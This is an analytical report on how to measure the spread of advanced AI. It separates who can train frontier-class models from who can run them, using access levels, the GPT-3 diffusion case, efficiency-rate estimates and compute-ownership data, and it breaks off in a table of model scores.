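# Who can build advanced AI and who can use it: measuring two kinds of spread for scenario work

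## Building an advanced AI model and using one

The diffusion of advanced AI is its spread from the organisation that first develops it to other companies, states, groups and individuals. Capacity to build spreads when another actor becomes able to train a highly capable model with its own computing power, data, methods and staff. Ability to use spreads when another actor becomes able to run, or lightly adapt, a model that someone else trained. The number of actors with each can differ by orders of magnitude. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies can pay, but at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The two numbers may not move in the same direction, so anyone measuring how far AI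 has spread has to decide first which of them to count.

### Training, weights and inference

Today's advanced models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. Developers train the network by repeatedly feeding it examples, checking its output and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The result is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has that file can run the model and alter it.

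Bengio and colleagues divide model development into stages. In pre-training, the developer exposes a neural network to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs). The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. Post-training then refines it with worked examples, human ratings, or rewards for answers that a program can check. This stage needs less computing power ("compute") but much more labour. One post-training technique, fine-tuning, is further training on a small amount of data to change how a model behaves. Outsiders can do this too, so a hospital could fine-tune a general model on its radiological images. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. When Bengio and colleagues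 wrote, the compute for a single frontier training run cost about $500 million, and they expected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

Running a finished model is called inference. One request costs almost nothing compared with training, but the cost still matters when measuring who can use advanced AI. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when the user pays for more steps. Two people with the same weights but different budgets therefore don't have quite the same capability.

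Developers also choose how much access to give. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access through its own service, sometimes only to selected customers (a restricted release). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses the term only for models that people can also freely modify and fine-tune. "Open source" is a stricter term that few of these models meet, because their developers usually withhold the training data and training code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, so the choice of release affects access to models close to the best in existence.

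### Scenario sets

A scenario set is a small group of described futures, often four or five, that planners use to test a policy because they can't predict which future they will get. Planners usually build one by listing the factors that are both important and highly uncertain, then giving each factor a different setting in each future. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* built its set from five such "critical uncertainties". One of them, "Ownership, access, and constraints", combined the control of AI systems with their accessibility.

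That bundling is awkward because a single setting from "closed" to "open" can't record both control and access. If two companies did all the frontier training and published last year's weights for everyone, control would be concentrated but access would be wide. The Government Office for Science has since replaced the set with *AI Scenarios 2030*, which rests on six critical uncertainties. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* lists access and adoption among them as separate items. Adoption is the share of people or firms who do use AI, which is smaller than the share who could. Capacity to build AI is separate from both. In one of the new scenarios, Global Government Forum reported, the US controls access to the AI systems while China is close behind. US control of access concerns use and China's position concerns building, and a reader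 could change either without changing the other.

Other scenario sets leave diffusion out. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030, as Bengio and colleagues present them, run from "progress stalls" to "progress accelerates" and vary in what AI systems can do. In "progress continues", the systems carry out many professional tasks that would take a person a month. That description fits both a world where a couple of companies rent out those systems under their own rules and one where anyone with a rack of GPUs can run them unsupervised. The dangers differ between these worlds even though the systems are equally capable, so a planner who cares about the difference needs a variable for diffusion.

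### Eight levels of access

"Access to AI" can mean anything from a free chatbot account to a data centre full of chips and a team that knows how to use them. The table ranks eight levels of access by how much the actor can do and, roughly, by the resources it needs. Rented resources count, since many actors rent their GPUs by the hour from cloud companies.

| Level | What the actor must have | Can the model's developer withdraw it? | Counts as |
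|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Using a finished product, such as a chatbot | A device, an internet connection, perhaps a subscription | Yes, by closing the account or the product | Use |
| 2. Querying the model through the developer's programming interface (API) | The same, plus some programming skill and a fee per request | Yes | Use |
| 3. Fine-tuning the model through that interface | The same, plus a set of training examples | Yes: the adapted model stays on the developer's machines | Use |
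| 4. Running downloaded weights | The weights, GPUs with enough memory to hold them, some engineering skill | No | Use |
| 5. Fine-tuning downloaded weights | The same, with more memory, plus training examples | No | Use |
| 6. Large-scale further training of someone else's base model | The base model's weights, a large cluster of GPUs, a large dataset, an experienced team | No, but the developer can keep its next base model to itself | Disputed |
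| 7. Training from scratch to a level that the frontier has already passed | A large cluster, a full training dataset, working methods, an experienced team | There is no outside developer to withdraw anything | Building |
| 8. Training at the frontier | The same on the largest scale of the day, plus methods that rivals may not have | As for level 7 | Building |

Bengio and colleagues give a similar seven-step scale, from "fully closed" to "fully open". It classifies what a developer releases, so it ends with publishing all the weights, data and code. A scale of what actors can do has to go further, because someone with all of those files may still lack the compute to train a comparable model.

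For an ordinary user, the largest practical jump is from querying a model to running one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argued that debates about openness had confused what developers make available with what people can use, and it worked out the hardware needed for several models of early 2025. One was Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its 405 billion weights fill 810 gigabytes at their original precision of two bytes each. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU that then cost about $25,000, holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes 11 of them. The working memory for the longest permitted input adds 123 gigabytes, which raises the total to 12 GPUs. A version compressed to one byte per weight runs on 8. The chips therefore cost $200,000 to $300,000, before servers and electricity. Fine-tuning all the weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about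 forty H100s by the same arithmetic, although methods that adjust only a small part of the model need less.

A customer of Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed no hardware and paid $15 for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or a fragment of one). At that date, far more people could use the closed model than could run the open-weight one on their own hardware. But small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) could run on a personal computer, with some loss of quality. A third party can also download open weights, host them and sell access by the token. Its customers are in much the same position as those at level 2, except that the host, not the original developer, can cut them off.

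The other important boundary also lies between levels 3 and 4. Below it, the developer can close an account, install a new filter or shut down the model, and everyone's access changes that day. These measures don't work above it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but copies stay on private machines and motivated people find them. The developer also can't make anyone install a safer version. Control depends on who holds the file, whatever the licence or stated policy. Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, but a week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network.

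The number of actors at the first three levels can therefore collapse overnight, while the number able to run a particular set of published weights hardly ever falls. A scenario in which governments or companies "switch off" access during a crisis makes sense for closed models, but not for models whose weights are already public.

Levels 7 and 8 count as building under any definition. Large-scale further training is harder to classify, because the actor supplies substantial compute and skill but could not have started without another developer's pre-training. Builders also depend on chip suppliers and often on cloud companies, but no other model developer can revoke their access to the model.

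### An earlier version of the distinction

The distinction between using AI and building it isn't new. In the early 2020s, companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Stability AI all announced that they were "democratising AI", and Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that speakers meant four things by this. Some meant democratising AI use, which is making the technology easier for a wide range of people to use through lower prices, simple interfaces and help with integration. Some meant democratising AI development, which is helping more people contribute to designing and making AI. The other two meanings were sharing the profits and sharing decisions about AI (governance).

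Seger and colleagues pointed out that these goals can conflict. If the public wants access to a system restricted, democratic governance of AI requires restricting it, which hinders democratic development. They also showed that people can benefit from an AI system without using it. Few people, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, would gain much from direct access to an AI tool for drug discovery, and others could use it to find toxins. A designated user could run the tool under controls, and the medicines could still reach everyone. So many people may benefit from a system that has few users, and adding users isn't good in itself.

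Their line between use and development differs from the line between using and building, though, so borrowing their categories for a measure will give odd results. They class model sharing as a way to democratise development. In their sense, anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, and modifies it at home is taking part in development, and so is a person who assembles an application with a "no-code" tool. Seger, in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, even counts smaller model size as a factor in democratising development, because small models need less compute to run. That is reasonable if the aim is participation, but all these people depend on a model that another organisation trained. If that organisation publishes nothing further, they are left with the model they have. An index of "development" based on downloads or modified versions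 could rise for years even if no additional actor became able to train a comparable model.

Another example is BLOOM, an open-weight language model released in 2022. More than 1,000 volunteers worked on it for a year, with coordination from the company Hugging Face and funding from the French government. The breadth of participation is impressive, but BLOOM adds only one actor, the collaboration, to a count of who can build such models, since there is no reason to think that the volunteers could have trained it separately.

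### GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Customers could query and, later, fine-tune the model through OpenAI's interface. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier traced what other organisations did next, using nine case studies based on public sources and exchanges with about 30 experts. The models are now obsolete, but the case remains useful as history because Cottier examined builders and users separately, at about the same level of capability.

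The ability to build such models spread quickly among leading developers. DeepMind, Google's sister company at the time, had produced a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but learned only from GPT-3 how useful such models were and how predictable the gains from making them larger were.

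Outside that small group, building was slow. Compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model of its class came from a company with more than $10 million in capital and machine-learning research among its main activities, working alone or with a university or state body. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, explicitly tried to build one but fell short.

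Outsiders had to wait much longer, 23 months, to obtain the weights of an equally good model. This was OPT-175B, which Meta trained to replicate GPT-3 and released in May 2022. It scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which just met Cottier's threshold for "equally good". Meta released the weights on application, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get them. BLOOM followed within months, and anyone could download it. Cottier estimated that by late 2022, hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run a GPT-3-class model on their own setup.

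The release of OPT-175B in May 2022 changed how actors typically obtained the weights of a GPT-3-class model. Before then, they normally got them by training a model themselves. None of the nine such models that Cottier identified from that period had widely accessible weights, so nearly everyone who held the weights of one had built it. After the release, more actors held OPT-175B's weights than had ever trained a model of that class. Nobody had become better at building models in the meantime, and Cottier also noted that people who already have a good model have less reason to build their own.

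He put prices on the difference. The final training run of GPT-3 cost about $12 million in compute, and the whole project, with its experiments and failed attempts, about $49 million. Meta paid about $1.7 million and $6 million respectively for OPT-175B two years later, mostly because of better chips and published know-how. Running was cheaper:

| Deployment of a GPT-3-class model, 2022 | Estimated compute cost |
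|---|---|
| 150 million English words from one copy of BLOOM on rented GPUs, in a day | $240 |
| The same number of words through OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 | $4,000 |
| Text equal to 1% of all tweets, for a year | $160,000 |
| A coding assistant that makes a million programmers 1 to 10% more productive | $2 million |
| The largest viable deployment | $2.6 million |

Cottier defined the "largest viable deployment" as the greatest volume of output that at least one actor could have produced by then and that would have been worth the price. He estimated that this deployment would cost about 20% as much as developing the model, with a 90% interval from 10% to 68%. He therefore argued that anyone who wants to limit diffusion should concentrate on development.

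The 20% is uncertain. Cottier warned that many of his estimates spanned an order of magnitude and that he was generalising from a few cases in one narrow field. In February 2023 he also withdrew the general claim, because he had badly underestimated how large deployments would become. He now thought that running the most successful commercial models took much more compute in total than developing them. He still regarded training as the higher barrier, and his reason seems right. A developer must pay for a training run up front and gets nothing from half of one, while a user can begin with a single rented machine and grow. The price of entry is what excludes actors, so the gap between $240 and several million dollars is a better measure of the barrier than the 20%.

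Both costs have since changed greatly. A frontier training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI had charged about $20 for a million tokens of output from GPT-3, while in early 2025 DeepSeek charged $1.10 for the same amount from a much better model.

### What every measure must state

The GPT-3 figures also show how easy it is to miscount actors. To produce a usable count, an analyst has to specify the actor, the capability level, the date, and whether the level is fixed or moves with the frontier.

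The unit of the count is the actor, which can be a person, a group, a company or a state. Cottier's best-known contrast compares hundreds to thousands of people with companies that have over $10 million. The contrast is useful, but dividing one number by the other would be meaningless because the units differ. A single company may employ hundreds of people who can run a large model.

The capability level needs a test that others can apply. Cottier counted a model as "GPT-3-like" only if its training used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, a stand-in for performance. GPT-3 used about three times that number. In 2022 DeepMind published a better training method, which cut the compute for an equivalent model to about a third, almost exactly the threshold. After one more improvement of that kind, an equally capable model would fall below the threshold and no longer count. Compute thresholds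 therefore become outdated as training methods improve. Performance tests also have problems, such as how to choose the benchmarks and an acceptable margin.

A model has several dates: when the developer finished it, when the developer announced it, and when anyone else could obtain it. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 and published the paper a year later. An observer who counted builders from public announcements in early 2021 would have missed DeepMind, which had already overtaken OpenAI.

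The number of actors who can build or use advanced AI depends most on whether "advanced" means a fixed or a moving level of capability. B(L, t) is the number of actors able at date t to train a model of capability L, and U(L, t) is the number able to run one. A fixed measure holds L constant, for example at the capability of the best model of April 2026. A moving measure sets L at F(t) − d, where F(t) is the frontier at date t and d is a distance behind it. Models within that distance are frontier-class. The distance may be a gap in benchmark scores or a number of months, but the analyst has to choose and state it.

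Trends in compute push the two versions of B in opposite directions. According to Bengio and colleagues, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year (3 is the central figure), while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If both trends continue for three years, a model of today's capability will take about one twenty-seventh of the compute it takes now, and a frontier model will take 125 times as much. More actors can then build a model at the fixed level, while fewer may be able to build one at the frontier. Two reports could therefore draw on the same data and disagree about whether the ability to build advanced AI is spreading or concentrating.

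U also depends on the level of model chosen. Independent use of models of about GPT-3's quality had spread widely by November 2022. In two and a half years, the number of people outside OpenAI who could run one on their own machines had risen from zero to hundreds or thousands. Google and DeepMind had several better models by then, but independent use of these had barely spread beyond the companies that trained them, and Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could simply download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

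## How to measure who can build a frontier-class model

No one can observe B(L, t), the count of builders, but an analyst can estimate it in four steps:

1. Choose the level L.
2. Estimate what it costs at date t to train a model of that level.
3. Estimate how many actors can pay that cost.
4. Correct the number for experiments, staff and methods, which a simple cost estimate leaves out.

The threshold chosen for "frontier-class" can change who counts as able to build such a model, even before budgets are considered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI models and hardware, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, its *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. At least two companies had built a frontier-class model if the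 term means scoring within five points of the best model, but only OpenAI had if it means within one point.

### From money to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a small formal model of how falling costs change who can train what. An actor invests i dollars in training compute. The function f_h, hardware price performance, turns those dollars into a number of arithmetic operations. The function f_a, algorithmic efficiency, turns the operations into performance p. Together:

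p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a language model's error in predicting text. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capability, the real problems a model can solve, because performance improves smoothly while a capability may appear suddenly once performance crosses a threshold.

Both functions improve over time as chips and training methods get better. As a result, a fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reach, which is called the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. A fixed budget also buys a better model over time, which is called the performance effect.

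To count builders, we can invert the equation. Let C(L, t) be the smallest investment that reaches level L at date t. Before any corrections, B(L, t) contains every actor that can spend C(L, t). The access effect lowers C for a fixed L, so more actors qualify each year.

The same improvements also help the actors who spend most, so leaders can stay ahead while capabilities spread. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, large compute investors are the first to reach a "Capability X." As efficiency improves, companies with moderate budgets can train a model that has it, and eventually individuals can too. By then the large investors have moved on to something better. They lose this advantage only where extra performance stops being useful. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left leaders little to gain and let everyone else catch up.

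Pilz and colleagues start from three simplifying assumptions, which they later relax. The first is that every actor's investment stays constant, although AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest spenders. The second is that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, although leading developers now publish little about their methods and some design their own chips. Relaxing either assumption widens the leaders' advantage. The third is that actors use only the models they train themselves. Relaxing it lets them also use models through APIs, published weights or stolen weights, which directly increases the number of users, not builders. A count of builders therefore has to allow for differences in budget growth and methods.

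### A worked count

Suppose that five companies can afford a $1 billion training run today. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it needs four more assumptions:

- The number of companies able to afford a run falls in proportion to its cost, so half as many can pay twice the price.
- All budgets grow 1.5-fold a year.
- The cost of reaching today's level falls threefold a year.
- The cost of a run at the frontier rises threefold a year.

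After t years, the number able to afford a run of cost C is 5 × 1.5ᵗ × ($1 billion ÷ C).

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of today's level | $1 billion | $333 million | $111 million |
| Companies able to build it | 5 | about 23 | about 100 |
| Cost of the new frontier | $1 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| Companies able to build at it | 5 | 2 or 3 | about 1 |

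The fixed-level count grows 4.5-fold each year, because budgets grow 1.5-fold and efficiency improves 3-fold. The frontier count halves each year, because the price of the largest run triples while budgets grow only 1.5-fold. Efficiency gains don't affect the frontier count, which shrinks whenever budgets grow more slowly than the price of the largest run.

These estimates depend heavily on the proportional rule, which has little support. If the number of companies were instead inversely proportional to the square root of the cost, about 23 could build a model at the old level after two years, and two or three could build one at the frontier. An analyst who has a real list of companies and their budgets should count from the list instead of using the rule.

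The estimate also depends on using the right growth rate. Published efficiency gains usually refer to compute, but budgets are in dollars, and a dollar buys more compute each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates three annual trends: hardware improves about 1.5-fold, investment in it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, they increase "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year. But investment is spending and doesn't make anything cheaper, so the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by 1.5 × 3, or 4.5-fold, a year. At that rate, the 100 companies become about 230. Using the tenfold figure instead would count the growth in budgets twice.

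### How fast the cost falls

Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that estimates of the gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table shows the example recalculated at four rates from that range, with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed level | Cost of today's $1 billion level after two years | Companies able to build it |
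|---|---|---|
| 3x | $111 million | about 100 |
| 6x | $28 million | about 400 |
| 16x | $4 million | about 2,900 |
| 60x | $280,000 | about 40,000 |

In every row, the frontier count is about one, but the fixed-level count varies by a factor of 400, so it matters where the rates come from.

The threefold rate is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The sixfold rate is the main result of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fitted a statistical model to compute, capability and time. As a check, the paper also looked for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one with less compute. Those comparisons gave rates from 2x to 400x a year,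 with a median of about 10x, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable".

The 16x and 60x rates both come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen score levels on a composite benchmark index, the author identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the decline in compute over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

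These studies measured different things. The threefold rate covers only pre-training, whereas MIRI's figures include post-training, which improved a lot once developers learned to train models to reason at length. MIRI's analysis also measured catch-up, which is how soon after someone reaches a capability with a given amount of compute someone can reach it with less. Followers know that the goal is achievable, can copy methods, and can train on a leader's outputs (distillation). Catch-up is the right measure for counting who can build a model at a fixed capability level. But it describes actors who have a leader to follow, and its pace might not hold if the leaders stopped releasing anything.

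The gain may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) set out to explain a total efficiency gain of roughly 22,000-fold. In its experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Most of the other innovations tested gave small gains that didn't grow with scale and totaled less than tenfold, according to MIT FutureTech's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If this is right, builders with small budgets gain less from algorithmic progress than a single average rate implies, and the lower rows of the table overstate what they can do. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³.

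The estimates are also noisy. Individual lines in MIRI's analysis ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall a year, and some rested on only two or three models. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result, because almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. When the author reran the analysis without them, the average dropped to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the method was too sensitive. The same critic's forecast for one score level implied a 13-fold fall over the following year. Overall, the author expected 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

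Anson Ho reviewed these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and settled on about 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. In the worked example, 10x gives about 1,100 companies after two years, while the two ends of the interval give 45 and 28,000. Any single figure for the number of future builders at a fixed level therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

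One comparison of actual prices supports the low end. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, cost about $43,000 in compute. A recent training program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) recounts. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, and part of it comes from cheaper hardware. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and if efficiency gains grow with scale, its cost should have fallen more slowly than a large model's. The comparison is still a reason not to treat 60x as the default. The price of using a model of fixed capability, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates falls 9x to 900x a year, is a poor guide to training costs because it also reflects competition between sellers and developers' efforts to make models cheap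 to run.

### Who has the compute

The best public data for the third step cover chips, since few companies publish their training budgets. Chips are counted in "H100-equivalents", which convert every chip into Nvidia H100s by its peak speed at low-precision arithmetic. Performance on real workloads doesn't track peak speed exactly, so small differences between counts mean little.

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought more than 100,000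 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, a significant number, but closing the gap would take millions.

Ownership is a poor guide to who can build, though. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a count of chip owners would leave out both of the companies behind the three scores quoted above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers had available in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined:

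| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These totals overstate the compute available for building models because they include inference. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. The estimates can still be used to check the proportional rule, under which the leader should have five times as much compute as the fifth-placed company. But OpenAI had less than three times as much as SpaceXAI, and four of the five companies had more than half of OpenAI's total. The rule therefore eliminates companies too quickly near the top.

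Budgets don't all grow at the same rate either. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If two of the five companies in the worked example grew their budgets threefold a year, both could still pay for the $9 billion run, so "about one" is probably too low an estimate for the frontier in two years. But a company whose budget grows 1.5-fold a year still falls further behind every year.

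In a more tentative estimate, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating supply, which it put at around 16 million H100-equivalents. Barnett suggests that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train. If it takes 100,000 and those GPUs are H100s, the remaining 8 million H100-equivalents could support 80 such runs at once. But much of this hardware runs recommendation systems for social media, serves cloud customers or generates images and video. Its owners would have to give up those uses to train a frontier model, so there are not necessarily 80 more potential builders.

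Capacity can still change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. The contract moved a large amount of training capacity from one developer to another without adding any chips.

### Experiments, staff and methods

Counting only the final training run makes building look much cheaper than it is. Before that run, a developer tests data, designs and training settings, and many of the tests fail. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on such work, not on the final runs of its released models. At GPT-3's ratio of about four to one between the whole project and the final run, the $1 billion run in the worked example would be part of a $4 billion project. Only about one company could then afford to build today, instead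 of five, and in two years about 25 could build a model at today's level, instead of 100. Comparing whole research budgets with whole project costs, rather than with the price of one run, avoids this error.

Followers can skip some experiments because leaders have shown what works. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines how much this saves developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho considers whether such companies could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on their models' outputs. He doubts they can out-invent companies that have more compute for experiments and pay early-career researchers about twice as much. Copying helps, but the leaders copy too, and a follower that learned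 a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run. MiniMax and Zhipu also still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't removed the need for experiments. Ho thinks training on leaders' outputs might cut the compute followers need severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

DeepSeek is the best evidence on the other side. Its R1 came out within months of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and did nearly as well on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, against a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. So an actor that uses a tenth of the compute in one training run may still reach a recent frontier level. But Ho thinks it probably can't stay near the frontier with a tenth of the leaders' total compute.

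The delay before followers catch up also gives a rough check on the efficiency rates. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's training compute, and both grow fourfold a year. The follower then reaches the leader's old level after 11 months if efficiency improves 3x a year, seven or eight months at 10x, and five months at 60x. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That lag fits a rate of 10x to 16x better than 3x or 60x, but the tenfold compute gap is an assumption, and a smaller gap would fit a lower rate.

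Once a run is cheap, staff become a tighter limit than money. If the price of today's level falls to $280,000, as in the 60x row, tens of thousands of companies could pay it, but far fewer have a team that could do the work. Barnett notes that the number of researchers who can meaningfully advance the frontier is still relatively small. Repeating an old result is easier, so the pool for a fixed level must be larger, but I know of no good count of it. A crude bound comes from assuming that capable teams multiply as fast as AI laboratories' headcount, whose growth *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives as about 140% a year. Five teams would then become 29 in two years, and staff would be a tighter limit than money in every row of the table, including the most cautious one.

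Training methods matter most below the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the effect of training compute from that of methods in 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. Among smaller models, some developers would have needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same performance. Ranking developers by budget is therefore a decent way to judge who can build a frontier model, but a poor way to judge who can match an older one, because a company with good methods and little money may do so before a richer one.

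It is safer to give a range for each company, with and without multiplying its budget by its efficiency factor. Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency varied 41-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles of models from the same developer, even after allowing for release date. One unusually efficient model is therefore weak evidence that its developer could do it again. Their factors also include the benefit of training on other models' outputs, which an actor can lose if the developers of those models restrict access.

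### Demonstrated and latent capacity

The four steps estimate latent capacity, meaning who could train a model of the chosen level if they decided to. Demonstrated capacity means who has already done so. An analyst can measure it from published models and their test scores without guessing at budgets, so it is the better starting point for a present-day count. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months. If frontier-class means within three months of the best model, the United States is the only country to have demonstrated the capacity throughout that period, but a 14-month threshold adds China.

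Measuring only demonstrated capacity leaves out actors who could build a frontier-class model but haven't, and those who have built one without disclosing it. Some who could build one prefer to buy access. Others are still trying to build one. Meta, for example, had nearly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and was spending heavily to catch up. A count of past models can't show how soon such a company will succeed, so it gives little warning of new builders.

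Benchmark scores can also overstate an actor's ability to build a frontier-class model. A company may have tuned its model to the benchmarks, trained it on a leading developer's outputs, or rented a cluster that it no longer has. A compute threshold can miss frontier-class models. One set at the size of GPT-4.5's training run would have missed its successor, GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less compute because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

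Estimates of latent capacity tend to be too high because it is easy to count chips that are already serving customers, assume that money can hire a team immediately, or treat the final training run as the full cost. They can also be too low when an actor rents chips abroad, hides its hardware or finds a more efficient training method. Chinese companies together owned roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, fewer than Anthropic alone used. An estimate based only on owned chips would have made it seem unlikely that several Chinese developers could each train models within a year of the frontier.

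Scenario writers should report demonstrated and latent capacity side by side, using the same level, date and unit of actor. Demonstrated capacity gives an approximate minimum for the present, after removing actors that have lost their chips, staff or access to other developers' models. Latent capacity, after the corrections, gives a maximum, and scenario writers should state what would turn it into demonstrated capacity. Meta might do this with a successful training run within months, while a bank or an oil company with the same money would have to hire a team, secure the chips and run experiments for a year or more.

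## How to measure who can use a frontier-class model

U(L, t), the number of actors able to run a model of capability L at date t, depends on four conditions. The model has to be obtainable, as a service or as a file of weights. Whoever controls it has to permit the actor to use it. The actor has to be able to pay for enough inference to do something useful, and has to know how to apply the model. All four must hold for an actor to use the model, so U can't exceed the number of actors that meet the most restrictive condition.

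Analysts should measure the four separately but not multiply the results. If 10% of companies have the money and 10% have the skills, the share with both could be anywhere from zero to 10%. It is probably well above the 1% that multiplication gives, because companies with the money tend to have the skills too.

### How to compute a lag

A closed model becomes obtainable when its developer opens a service, and that date is easy to find. For open-weight models the usual measure is the lag, which is how long after the first closed model at a given level an open-weight one appears. To compute it, take an open-weight model's score and release date, find the first closed model with at least that score, and subtract the dates. These scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index come from Epoch AI:

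| Model | Weights | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Closed | 5 February 2026 | 155.28 |
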